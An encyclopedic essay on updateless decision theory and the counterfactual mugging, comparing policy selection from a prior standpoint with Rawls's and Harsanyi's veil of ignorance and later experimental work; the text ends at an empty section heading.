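# Policy selection from behind a veil of ignorance: should an agent follow the policy its prior self would have chosen?

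## Choosing a policy before learning one's situation

In policy selection, an agent, which may be a person or a machine, asks which rule for acting it would have chosen before it learned the facts of its situation, and then follows that rule. The more familiar method is to pick the act that looks best given everything one now knows. The two methods lead to the same act in most of daily life, but decision theorists have built cases in which those methods lead to different acts, and they disagree about which act is then right. Policy selection resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in ethics in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place in society they will hold.

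### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) presents the standard test case. A being called Omega tosses a fair coin. Omega never lies, and it reliably predicts what the agent would do, even in situations that never arise. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

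To the agent, paying the $100 now seems absurd, because the toss is over and the $10,000 will never come. Nesov also rules out the obvious ways the agent could still benefit from paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to build. The reader may even suppose that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of a many-worlds universe, so that hardly any copy of the agent receives the reward.

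The sums come out differently from a standpoint before the toss:

| Rule | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

After tails only the third column matters, and there refusing is better by $100. Paying is the better rule before the toss only because what the agent receives after heads depends on what it would do after tails. If Omega gave everyone $10,000 after heads, a payer could expect $4,950 and a refuser $5,000, so no one would have a reason to pay. Omega's forecast does not have to be perfect, though. If it is right with probability *q*, whichever rule the agent follows, paying is worth 5,000*q* − 50 dollars before the toss and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *q*), so paying is better when *q* exceeds 0.505.

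A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Nesov's case has two possible observations, heads and tails, and only tails calls for a choice, so the table has only two rows. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns before making those observations, here one half for each side of the coin. Updating means revising those probabilities by ruling out whatever an observation shows to be false. An agent that updates on tails gives heads a probability of zero, so the $10,000 no longer affects its calculation.

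A policy is ex ante optimal if it has the highest expected value under the prior, before any observation. In the mugging, that policy is to pay. Updated choice means choosing the act with the highest expected value given everything one now knows, which leads the agent to keep its $100. Updateless choice means following the policy that is best from the earlier standpoint, which leads the agent to pay. The earlier standpoint is the state of knowledge from which one compares policies, and it may be real or imagined. Nesov's agent has to imagine it, because the agent never knew the terms of the deal before the toss.

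An "updateless" agent still uses what it observes. It has to notice that the coin landed tails to know that its policy now calls for paying. Meacham (2010) makes this point in *Binding and Its Consequences* about his own closely related theory, in which the agent's present beliefs don't affect how policies are ranked but do determine which of the winning policy's instructions applies.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

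Most decision theorists agree that a rational agent maximises expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if one performs the act, then adds the products. The phrase "if one performs the act" is ambiguous, because an act can raise the probability of an outcome either by helping to cause it or merely by being evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence that the next toss will also give heads, but does nothing to cause it.

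Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* gives the expected utility of an act *a* as the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of Cr(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*), where Cr is the agent's degree of belief and U is its utility. The expression do(*a*) stands for an imagined intervention that sets the act to *a* and changes only what the act can influence, which excludes the past.

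Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome when the act is treated as evidence about what will happen. In effect, an EDT agent chooses the act that would be the best news. The formula is the same except that the ordinary conditional probability Cr(*o* | *a*) replaces the causal one. That probability is the agent's degree of belief that *a* and *o* will both come true, divided by its degree of belief that *a* will.

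The two theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

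A CDT agent reasons that its choice cannot change what is in the box. If *p* is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about the contents. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the expected values for someone who is 95% confident in the forecast. One-boxing has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, while two-boxing has 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. Barnett notes that any reliability above 50.05% is enough to make an EDT agent take one box.

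Philosophers have argued over the problem for more than fifty years without settling it. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers ask us to imagine a friend who can see inside the opaque box. She would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw, so one may as well follow her advice without hearing it. Two-boxers say they end up poorer because the predictor gave one-boxers better options. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than other travellers, but not because of where they sit.

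Although EDT agents take predictions seriously, they refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, as CDT agents do. Barnett, whose version has stakes of $5 and $1,000,000, explains that both kinds of agent first take account of everything they have observed, including that the coin landed tails. For the CDT agent, paying loses $100 and has no other effect on its fortunes. For the EDT agent, the probability of receiving the reward given tails is zero whether or not it pays. Both agents are therefore comparing −$100 with $0. In Newcomb's problem, the agent does not yet know what the box holds, so its choice can still be evidence about whether the million is there. After tails, paying is at most evidence about what Omega would have done had the coin landed heads, which no longer affects how much money the agent gets.

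This result depends on the agent being sure that it is not a simulation Omega is running to make the forecast. An agent that doubts this could have an ordinary causal reason to pay, because its answer might decide the reward. Without that doubt, the dispute about updating is separate from the dispute between CDT and EDT. One can evaluate whole policies by their causal effects or by what they are evidence for, and Meacham's formula allows either.

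### Where the idea came from

Nesov published his case on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, and ended by asking readers whether giving up the $100 could count as winning. A reader's comment there mentions an earlier version by someone named Korff, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007. Later in 2009, Wei Dai posted a general theory on the same forum in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai wanted to combine ideas from the forum's discussions, partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer there, had yet to publish his own theory. The post described a decision algorithm for an AI that chooses its output for each input without explicitly updating. Dai's first example was the counterfactual mugging, with the coin reversed so that the request comes after heads. The proposal was later named updateless decision theory (UDT), which now refers to a family of theories.

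In works published between 1987 and 1994, the academic philosophers Michael Bratman, Edward McClennen and David Gauthier had each already proposed ways in which an agent's earlier plans or resolve could affect what it is rational to do later. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which generalises Dai's theory, lists Gauthier, Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn among those who had proposed related ideas.

Of these, Meacham came closest to updateless choice as defined above. He was answering a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had studied agents that follow standard decision theory into disaster through a series of individually reasonable choices. They blamed the agents' inability to bind themselves in advance, not the theory. Meacham objected that under other decision rules, such agents would avoid the disaster without binding themselves. One such rule is his "cohesive decision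 theory", under which an agent performs the act that belongs to the best comprehensive strategy. A comprehensive strategy is a policy covering every decision problem, and the agent's initial beliefs determine which one is best. Unlike the accounts of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen, Meacham's rule doesn't require an agent to have made a plan or a commitment, or to have unusual willpower, so it can apply to an agent like Nesov's, who never had an occasion to plan.

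### Best policy, rational act, successor's policy

Discussions of counterfactual mugging often conflate three questions: which policy is best to have, which act is rational now, and which policy one would build into a successor.

There is little dispute about which policy is best to have. Someone who knew the terms before the toss would want to be a person who pays, and could arrange to become one. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it turns Omega down. After tails, refusing would then cost $1,000 and paying would cost $100, so even an agent that updates on the result of the toss would pay. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that defenders of CDT can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and still hold that taking one box is irrational. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial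 that one should commit to one-boxing if one can do so before the prediction. He adds that someone bound in this way no longer makes a decision, but executes the plan like an automaton.

Getting from the best policy to the rational act therefore takes a further premise. A commenter on Nesov's post says that if you want to be the sort of person who does something when the occasion comes, you had better do it when the occasion comes. Barnett defends a more careful version, on which choosing an act in a given problem amounts to choosing to be, and to have been, the kind of agent who acts that way. The causal decision theorist James Joyce denies this. In his view, a two-boxer may well wish she had the options that a one-boxer gets, but those options are not available to her. The dispute over paying Omega depends largely on who is right, because Nesov's agent had no warning and no contract, so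 only its own reasoning could lead it to pay.

A case from Derek Parfit challenges the premise. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to flee. Taking the drug is rational, but Parfit regarded the man's raving afterwards as irrational. If he is right, the best disposition to have can produce irrational acts. Barnett answers that the raving is rational because it is part of the best available course of action. That reply will persuade only those who already accept that an act is rational if the policy behind it is.

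The other case is Barnett's own, built on a suggestion by Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the person considering it. Anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. But this person cannot remember whether she preregistered, and assigns probability *p* to having done so. Joining is then worth 50*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 50 dollars, so she should join only if *p* is at least one half. If she probably didn't preregister, it would be foolish to join because joining is part of the best plan. Barnett's theory avoids this mistake by comparing only policies that differ in the present act, and by treating last year's preregistration as an uncertain fact outside the agent's control. The best policy therefore depends on which choices one treats as still open.

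Some philosophers think that a gap between the best policy and the recommended act is itself a fault in a decision theory. Meacham, following Brian Skyrms, calls a decision rule self-recommending when the strategies of an agent who follows it are among those it ranks highest. EDT fails this test in the mugging because, before the toss, it ranks the policy of paying above the policy that an EDT agent will carry out. Meacham treats such failures as a prima facie reason to look for another rule, but he allows that other considerations could outweigh it.

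Which successor an agent should build depends on what the agent knows when building it. Suppose an engineer is programming a machine to deal with Omega. If she works before the toss, and Omega will make its forecast by examining the finished program, she should build a machine that pays. This follows from CDT alone, because her programming causes the forecast. If she starts work after the coin has landed tails and wants to keep the $100, she should build one that refuses. In either case, she does not need to decide whether paying is rational for the machine. A commenter on Dai's post turns the builder's standpoint into a decision rule for the machine, "do what my creator would want me to do", and notes that a machine following it would pay, since paying maximised the creator's expected utility when the creator wrote the code.

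Barnett separates the question of which decision theory to build into an AI from the question of which theory of rational choice is correct, for two reasons. First, a builder can ignore decision problems that the machine will never meet in practice, but an account of ideal rationality has to give the right answer in those cases too. Second, the builder may have aims that the machine does not share, such as avoiding a catastrophe for humanity, so the theory that best serves the machine's goals could be the wrong one to install.

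## The veil of ignorance in Rawls and Harsanyi, and a single agent's version of it

John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi used a veil of ignorance to work out what a just society would be like, but they disagreed about how a rational person would choose behind it. An agent that picks a policy before learning its situation faces much the same question.

### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people in an "original position" who must agree, once and for all, on principles for the basic institutions of their society, such as its constitution, its economy and the family. Each party tries to do as well as it can for itself and whatever it cares about, and the veil of ignorance keeps the agreement fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties do not know their class, race, gender, talents, religion or values,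 or how rich their society is. They do know the general findings of economics, psychology and biology, and that everyone needs what Rawls calls primary goods, which include rights, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect.

Rawls hides so much because people with more knowledge could tailor the principles to suit themselves. In John Locke's social contract, the parties know everything about themselves, and most of them accept a state in which only men of property hold political rights. Rawls also thought that hiding the chooser's identity was not enough. A chooser who knew everyone's actual desires would have to count the prejudices people acquire in a segregated society, and Rawls wanted principles for judging such a society.

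Rawls argues that the parties would prefer his principles to any form of utilitarianism. His principles guarantee everyone the same basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. One of them, the difference principle, allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

Rawls does not let the parties estimate their chances of ending up in any particular position. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, reports that Rawls conceded that if people in complete ignorance use probabilities at all, it is reasonable for them to treat every possibility as equally likely. But Rawls held that probabilities need some basis in fact, and the parties have none. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, adds that a party estimating its chance of being poor would be trying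 to work out what the veil hides.

Without probabilities, the parties cannot calculate expected values. Rawls thinks they should use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He says maximin makes sense when a person has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, when the guaranteed minimum is good enough that they care little about getting more, and when the other options could have intolerable outcomes. He does not recommend it for decisions in general. He later said that the lack of probabilities matters much less than the other two conditions.

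Freedom of conscience is his clearest example. A party that chose utilitarianism might turn out to belong to a religious minority whose persecution raised average welfare. Rawls thought that anyone who would risk this for a chance of extra benefit does not take religious convictions seriously. The parties can never renegotiate, and they must expect to keep the agreement willingly even if they end up among the worst off. Rawls calls this second consideration the strains of commitment.

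The maximin argument mainly supports the basic liberties and fair opportunity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it gives no reason to prefer the difference principle to an alternative that guarantees the same liberties and opportunities, plus a social minimum, and then maximises average utility, so Rawls needs other arguments against that alternative.

### Harsanyi's equal chances

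Harsanyi used the same device in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls first published the idea in 1957. In Harsanyi's version, someone choosing between societies of *n* people assumes a probability of 1/*n* of being each of them, and maximises expected utility. If the members' utilities are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the chooser's expected utility is their average, (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, so the chooser always picks the society with the higher average utility.

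Harsanyi's veil is thinner than Rawls's. The chooser knows what everyone's life is like and what everyone wants, but not which of these people he or she will be. The chooser must also imagine having each person's tastes. For example, Harsanyi says that to judge whether a dormitory should serve a lot of fish, one has to ask whether the students like fish. His method therefore requires comparisons of utility between people, which Rawls distrusted. Harsanyi thought them possible in principle because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences.

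Suppose there are two possible societies of ten people. Society A gives nine people a utility of 100 and one person 10. Society B gives nine people 50 and one person 20. The averages are 91 and 47, so Harsanyi's chooser picks A. Someone using maximin compares 10 with 20 and picks B.

If *p* is the probability of being the worst-off person, A is worth 100 − 90*p* and B is worth 50 − 30*p*. An expected-utility maximiser therefore prefers B only if *p* exceeds 5/6, although just one person in ten is in the worst position. Harsanyi objects to maximin in general because people who follow it act as if they were certain, or nearly certain, to get the worst outcome, and he sees no possible justification for assigning that outcome such a high probability. In his example, a New Yorker must choose between a tedious job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Maximin requires staying in New York because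 the plane to Chicago might crash, however small the risk.

Rawls's defenders can accept that maximin is a foolish rule for choosing a job. They claim that choosing a society's basic principles is different, because that choice is irrevocable and puts everything at stake. For them, the choice between A and B depends on what the numbers stand for. Rawls's case for maximin is strongest if 10 means a life without basic rights and 20 means a tolerable one, but if 10 already means a decent life, his own conditions for using maximin are not met.

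Harsanyi's equal probabilities also need a defence. He argues that nobody can avoid using subjective probabilities, because anyone choosing between $100 if a candidate wins and $100 if that candidate loses reveals which result they treat as at least as likely. But this shows at most that the parties will act on some probabilities, not that those probabilities should be equal. To justify equal probabilities, Harsanyi appeals either to the principle of indifference, which assigns them when there is no reason to favour any possibility, or to the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. If he relies on the moral principle, the veil does not prove that people count equally, because he has already assumed that they do in setting up the choice.

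Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi to an assumption of expected utility theory called continuity. If someone prefers P to Q and Q to R, continuity implies that some gamble between P and R is exactly as good for them as Q, so a small enough risk of even a terrible outcome can be worth taking. Daskal thinks a follower of Rawls would most naturally reply by rejecting continuity, at least where basic liberties are at stake. He argues that this would not save the difference principle, though it might support part of the principle of equal liberties.

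Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the two models express different moral ideals, and that the dispute is not a technical one about decision theory. Rawls's model represents autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. If Moehler is right, an agent with no moral aims cannot decide how to treat Omega just by working out whether Rawls or Harsanyi described justice better.

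### The two sides of the coin as two positions

The counterfactual mugging can be laid out like the choice between societies, with the agent after heads in one position and the agent after tails in the other. Under the policy of paying, the agent after heads gets 10,000 and the agent after tails loses 100. Under the policy of refusing, both get 0.

| Choice | Payoff in each position | Average | Worst |
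|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 100 for nine people, 10 for one | 91 | 10 |
| Society B | 50 for nine people, 20 for one | 47 | 20 |
| Pay after tails | $10,000 after heads, −$100 after tails | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 after heads, $0 after tails | $0 | $0 |

An agent that maximises expected value from the earlier standpoint pays, and one that uses maximin refuses, so updateless choice is closer to Harsanyi's procedure than to Rawls's. Maximin leads to the same act as updated choice here only because Omega asks for money in the worse position. The maximin agent would refuse even if Omega asked for one cent and offered a million dollars.

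Rawls himself need not recommend refusing. None of his conditions for using maximin holds, because the coin has a known chance of one half, the loss of $100 is tolerable, and the agent would care a good deal about gaining $10,000. Gustafsson argues that Rawls allowed the parties to use probabilities with an objective basis, and the chance of a coin landing heads is one of these.

The resemblance to Harsanyi has limits too. His chooser gives the positions equal weight because each belongs to a person, whereas an updateless agent weights them by its prior, which makes them equal here only because the coin is fair. If heads had one chance in 200, paying would be worth $50 − $99.50 = −$49.50 before the toss, and the best policy would be to refuse. Averaging the two positions equally would still favour paying. Since only one person is involved, there is no average over people to take, and the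 agent is simply calculating ordinary expected utility before the toss.

### Persons and possible selves

Rawls and Harsanyi hide information from the chooser for a moral reason. Someone who knows he is rich may favour the rich, which is unfair to others. An updateless agent, by contrast, may be entirely selfish. It ignores the result of the toss when ranking policies because, judged before the toss, agents that do so can expect more money.

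Harsanyi distinguishes personal preferences from moral ones. A man who prefers capitalism because he knows it makes him rich has a natural personal preference, Harsanyi says, but he is not making a moral judgement. To make one, he would have to set aside what he knows about his own position. This distinction gives no reason to think he is irrational to act on his personal preference. So even if the veil is the right test of justice, someone who refuses to pay Omega could reply that the mugging raises no question of justice.

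The mugging does avoid one well-known objection to Harsanyi. Rawls complained that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. Weithman (2025) explains in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that Rawls thought they had taken a principle for distributing benefits over the stages of one life and applied it to different people. A person may sensibly accept a painful year for the sake of a better decade. It does not follow that one person should suffer so that nine others can prosper, because the nine people's gains do not compensate the one. In the mugging, a single person weighs their own possible loss against their own possible gain.

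Yet in society A all ten people exist, and nine of them enjoy a utility of 100. The coin lands only one way, so after tails the agent in the heads position is only a possible person. The actual agent gives up $100, and nobody receives the $10,000. Paying is easier to justify than a sacrifice between persons in one respect, because the same individual faced the risk and had the prospect of gain, but harder in another, because a sacrifice between persons at least benefits somebody.

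Moral philosophers dispute how much the number of people matters even in cases without a predictor. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue that one person who may fare well or badly can reasonably trade one prospect against the other, while two people with those two fates have competing claims. Parfit (2012), in *Another defence of the priority view*, answers their objections to his view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Both sides discuss choices made while the person's fate is still open, whereas the agent facing Omega already knows its fate.

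An agent could close the gap by caring about what happens in the world where the coin landed the other way. According to the LessWrong post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, an agent that has preferences about counterfactual worlds, perhaps because it believes they exist, has a reason to pay if it follows evidential decision theory, but not if it follows orthodox CDT. Both positions then look much more as if someone occupies them. But this changes what the agent wants, and an agent that cares only about the money it will actually receive has no such reason to pay.

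### A standpoint no one has occupied

No one has ever been in the original position, and Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement people would have made there does not bind them as an actual agreement does. A writer at Econlib (2014), an economics site, put this more bluntly, saying that actual promises carry some moral force but promises one would have made in ignorance of obvious facts about oneself carry none.

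Rawls can reply that he never meant the original position to create new obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a way to work out what follows from convictions we already hold. Most people already believe that race or wealth should not decide who gets to vote, and the veil helps them apply that belief consistently. But this reply is open to the Econlib writer's further objection that people must first agree which facts are morally objectionable grounds for a preference, so the veil cannot settle a dispute between an egalitarian and a libertarian who disagree about those grounds.

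A single agent can be better placed than Rawls's parties, because it may really have occupied the earlier standpoint. Before the toss it had its own prior and aims, and if it knew Omega's terms, it could have made a plan or a commitment. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* distinguishes such an agent from one that is "born into" the problem and never had the chance to commit. Nesov's agent is in the second position because it hears the terms only after the coin has landed, so Dworkin's objection applies to it too.

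Rawls's reply is harder to adapt to this agent. Adapting it would require showing that the agent already accepts that the result of the toss should not affect its choice. People who think a voter's race is irrelevant to voting rights can explain why. But this agent wants money, and the result of the toss determines how much it can still get.

### When the earlier self does not know who it will be

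In the ordinary mugging, the agent knows before the toss who it will be afterwards, since it will have the same bank account and desires whichever side comes up. We can remove this knowledge by replacing the coin toss with two strangers, Ann and Ben. Omega asks Ann for $100, and it gives Ben $10,000 if it has predicted that Ann will pay.

If Ann cares only about her own money, a policy of paying would never have served her aims, because she was always going to be Ann. But someone who did not know whether they were Ann or Ben, and had an equal chance of being either, would expect to gain $4,950 from that policy, just as the agent in the mugging does before the toss. Ann's earlier self would tell her to refuse, so if she should reason as though she did not know who she was, it must be for a reason like Harsanyi's, that Ben's interests count as much as hers.

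Hiding identity also raises the question of whose desires the earlier self should try to satisfy. Harsanyi's chooser takes on the desires of each person in turn, while an updateless agent ordinarily keeps its own. In a discussion of *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics*, another LessWrong post, a commenter suggested that updateless theories might need a veil of ignorance over the decider's identity, or a ban on selfish utility functions. A reply objected that what an agent values is part of the description of the problem and should not be set by a decision theory. If that is right, an agent can be fully updateless without caring about anyone else.

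### What the parties would choose

Harsanyi's challenge to Rawls assumes that each party is equally likely to be anyone in society, but Gustafsson argues that the parties would reject the difference principle even if they had no idea how likely they were to be anyone in particular. In his simplest case, a society of two people, Alice and Bob, can choose an arrangement that gives each of them a well-being of 2, or one in which a fair coin decides whether Alice gets 5 and Bob 1, or the reverse. The worse-off person has 1 whichever way the coin lands, so a difference principle applied to final outcomes favours the certain 2. But the coin toss gives Alice and Bob each an expected well-being of 3, so a party can expect to do better with the toss without knowing the probability of being Alice.

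Rawls could apply the difference principle to expectations instead, and Gustafsson thinks he did. Then the principle favours the coin toss. Gustafsson's reply is a case with two stages:

- Society can choose an arrangement that gives both people 4.
- It can instead let a fair coin decide who gets 9 and who gets 1. After the toss, it may still switch to an arrangement that gives both people 3.

Before the toss, the plan to use the coin and stick with the result gives each person an expected well-being of 5, so the difference principle favours it. After the toss, one person has only 1, and the same principle favours switching, which leaves both people with 3. If the parties foresee this, they avoid the coin and get 4 each. Either way, both do worse in expectation than if they could stick to the plan.

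This resembles the problem that updated choice causes in the mugging. In both cases a rule favours a plan before a toss but not afterwards, though for different reasons. In Gustafsson's case, a society that maximises average well-being would stick with the result, because after the toss the average is still 5 if it does and only 3 if it switches. In the mugging, even an agent that maximises expected value changes its mind, because what it receives after heads depends on what it would do after tails.

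Gustafsson considers a "resolute" difference principle, modelled on Edward McClennen's theory of planning, under which society keeps to the plan that was best at some privileged time. He finds no satisfactory choice for that time. The founding of a society is rarely a precise moment, and later members have no reason to care about expectations calculated then. Generations overlap, so they cannot each have their own starting point. Rawls also wanted people to be able to enter the original position at any time and reach the same principles. A single agent that wants to judge policies from an earlier standpoint must also specify which one.

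The argument requires that the parties be allowed to use the coin's known chances. In his revised edition, Rawls wrote that the veil excludes "all knowledge of likelihoods", which seems to forbid this. Gustafsson takes Rawls to mean only probabilities about the parties' actual society and their place in it, since otherwise they could not assess principles for distributing risks. Gustafsson also has to assume that the parties are not extremely averse to risk, but Rawls denied that his own argument relied on any special aversion to risk.

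In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) defends a position between Rawls and Harsanyi. She keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but lets the parties give extra weight to bad outcomes. The risk-weighted value of a gamble with two outcomes is the value of the worse outcome plus the possible improvement multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the improvement. Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which *r*(*p*) = *p*. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², so that a 90% chance of an improvement adds only 81% of its value.

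For this cautious person, society A is worth 10 + 0.81 × 90 = 82.9 and society B is worth 20 + 0.81 × 30 = 44.3, so they still prefer A. They would prefer B only if *r*(0.9) were below 1/6, which would be a very severe discount on a 90% chance. Someone for whom *r* is zero at every probability below 1 considers only the worst outcome, as maximin requires. Before the toss, the same cautious person would also choose the policy of paying Omega, since it is worth −100 + 0.25 × 10,100 = $2,425. Only an extreme departure from Harsanyi's attitude to risk would therefore reverse the answer in the mugging.

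Buchak holds that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we do not know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She concludes that a just society gives more weight to people who are worse off, without ignoring anyone. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020), Jacob Nebel objects that her use of the veil leads to choices that rational individuals would unanimously oppose and choices that guarantee worse distributions.

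Weithman disputes the equal-chance assumption instead. A party's chance of belonging to a social class depends on how many people are in it, so the parties would need to know how large each class would be under every principle they consider. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this, because it depends on things like how people trade off work against leisure, how envious they are and what wages they will accept.

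Buchak had already asked what would follow if we could know what share of people an arrangement would put in each class, for instance from a law that it always puts 60% in the upper class. She argued that this knowledge would not help any party favour itself, so the veil need not hide it. Weithman agrees that it would not make the parties partial, but replies that such regularities would hold only under particular economic, cultural and technological conditions, while the parties are choosing fundamental principles. In his view, those principles must also meet moral ideals more demanding than impartiality. He allows that Buchak's theory may suit other questions of distribution. His objection has little force in counterfactual mugging, where Omega states the odds, but it would matter to an agent that needed a prior over every situation it might face.

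### Choosing by the news

In *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) ask what the parties would choose if they might belong to any generation. Decisions about saving affect who will be born. If the parties think their agreement will cause a society to adopt certain principles, they can reason that nobody whose existence depends on the agreement can be taking part in it. They can then conclude that they are the first generation, which the veil was meant to hide from them. Since they care only about their own standard of living, they will save nothing and leave no descendants.

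Gustafsson and Mogensen's solution is to have the parties treat their choice as evidence about which principles society follows, not as a cause. The parties follow EDT, so they pick the principle they would be happiest to learn they had picked. They also assume, as Rawls does, that every generation complies with the principles of justice, so choosing a principle that requires saving is good news because it indicates that earlier generations saved for them. The parties cannot affect what those generations did, just as the agent in Newcomb's problem cannot affect what is in the opaque box. A party that viewed its choice this way but followed CDT would have no reason to prefer one principle to another.

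Like the mugging, the proposal combines a veil with a connection between positions. The veil keeps the parties from using facts about their own position, and the evidential view connects what they choose with what people in other positions do. In the mugging, Omega's forecast makes that connection. EDT also needs the veil, because an EDT agent that knows the coin landed tails refuses to pay.

Not knowing who one will be becomes more difficult when the number of people is uncertain. In one of Gustafsson and Mogensen's cases, the first generation has a well-being of 5 if it does not save. If it saves, it has 1, and there is a one-half chance that a second generation of equal size will exist and have 13. The value of saving to someone behind the veil depends on how one counts the positions:

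| How the parties count | Value of saving | Compared with not saving (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average the well-being that each generation can expect if it exists | (1 + 13)/2 = 7 | Better |
| Treat all three possible positions as equally likely | (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5 | Equal |
| Give each chance outcome one half, then divide it equally among the generations in that outcome | ((1 + 13)/2 + 1)/2 = 4 | Worse |

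Gustafsson and Mogensen defend the method that gives a value of 4. The other two can each lead to a plan that is worse for everyone whatever happens. In one two-stage case, treating possible positions as equally likely leads the first generation to a plan that gives it 1 or 17, depending on a chance event, when another available plan would have given it 2 or 18. Neither plan has a second generation. The method they favour leads the parties to maximise expected average well-being, a form of Harsanyi's conclusion. They concede that familiar objections to average utilitarianism might count against deriving justice from a veil at all.

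### Experiments with people behind a veil

From the 1980s on, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran experiments in which they asked small groups to agree on a rule for distributing income before the members learned their own incomes. Most groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum, and hardly any chose the difference principle. Such a rule could favour either of the two societies described earlier, because a minimum of 10 would permit society A and a minimum of 15 would rule it out.

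Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested whether reasoning behind a veil changes people's later decisions. Some participants first considered a dilemma as if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, then judged the same kind of dilemma in its ordinary form. They made more utilitarian choices than participants who had not done the exercise. The effect appeared in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical case, a policy question about self-driving cars, and a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity. The researchers also ruled out some other explanations, including anchoring, practice with probabilities and simply taking another person's perspective.

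In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (2021), Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked whether a scarce ventilator in the COVID-19 pandemic should go to a younger or an older patient. Some participants were asked which policy they would want if they did not know whether they were young or old. In a study of 414 people and a replication with 1,276, this shifted opinion towards saving younger patients. The change was largest among older participants, who had opposed that policy and now supported it.

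Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialist ethics. The experiments are good evidence that the exercise can make people less self-serving and that it continues to influence later decisions. But the conclusion that those later decisions are right also requires the premise that an impartial choice of this kind is the correct test. If one person must die to save five, someone with an equal chance of being any of the six survives with probability 5/6 when the five are saved, and 1/6 when they are not. Almost any rule for choosing under risk favours saving the five at those odds, so the result cannot show that Harsanyi was right to supply equal odds or that Rawls was wrong to withhold them.

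The results provide even less guidance on whether to pay Omega. An older person who gives up a claim to a ventilator does so for a younger patient who needs it, but if the agent pays after the coin lands tails, no one would receive the $10,000.

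## Deciding what the earlier self is allowed to know

An agent that wants to follow the policy its earlier self would have chosen has to decide which earlier self it means. Preston Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) points out that a proposal by Gauthier leaves this open. Gauthier proposes that an agent should act on a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time, but he does not say which time. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan before the predictor makes its forecast is to take one box, and the best plan afterwards is to take both, so the proposal gives no answer. The counterfactual mugging has the same problem, because an earlier self that doesn't know how the coin lands favours paying, and one that knows it lands tails favours refusing.

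### Beliefs the agent once held

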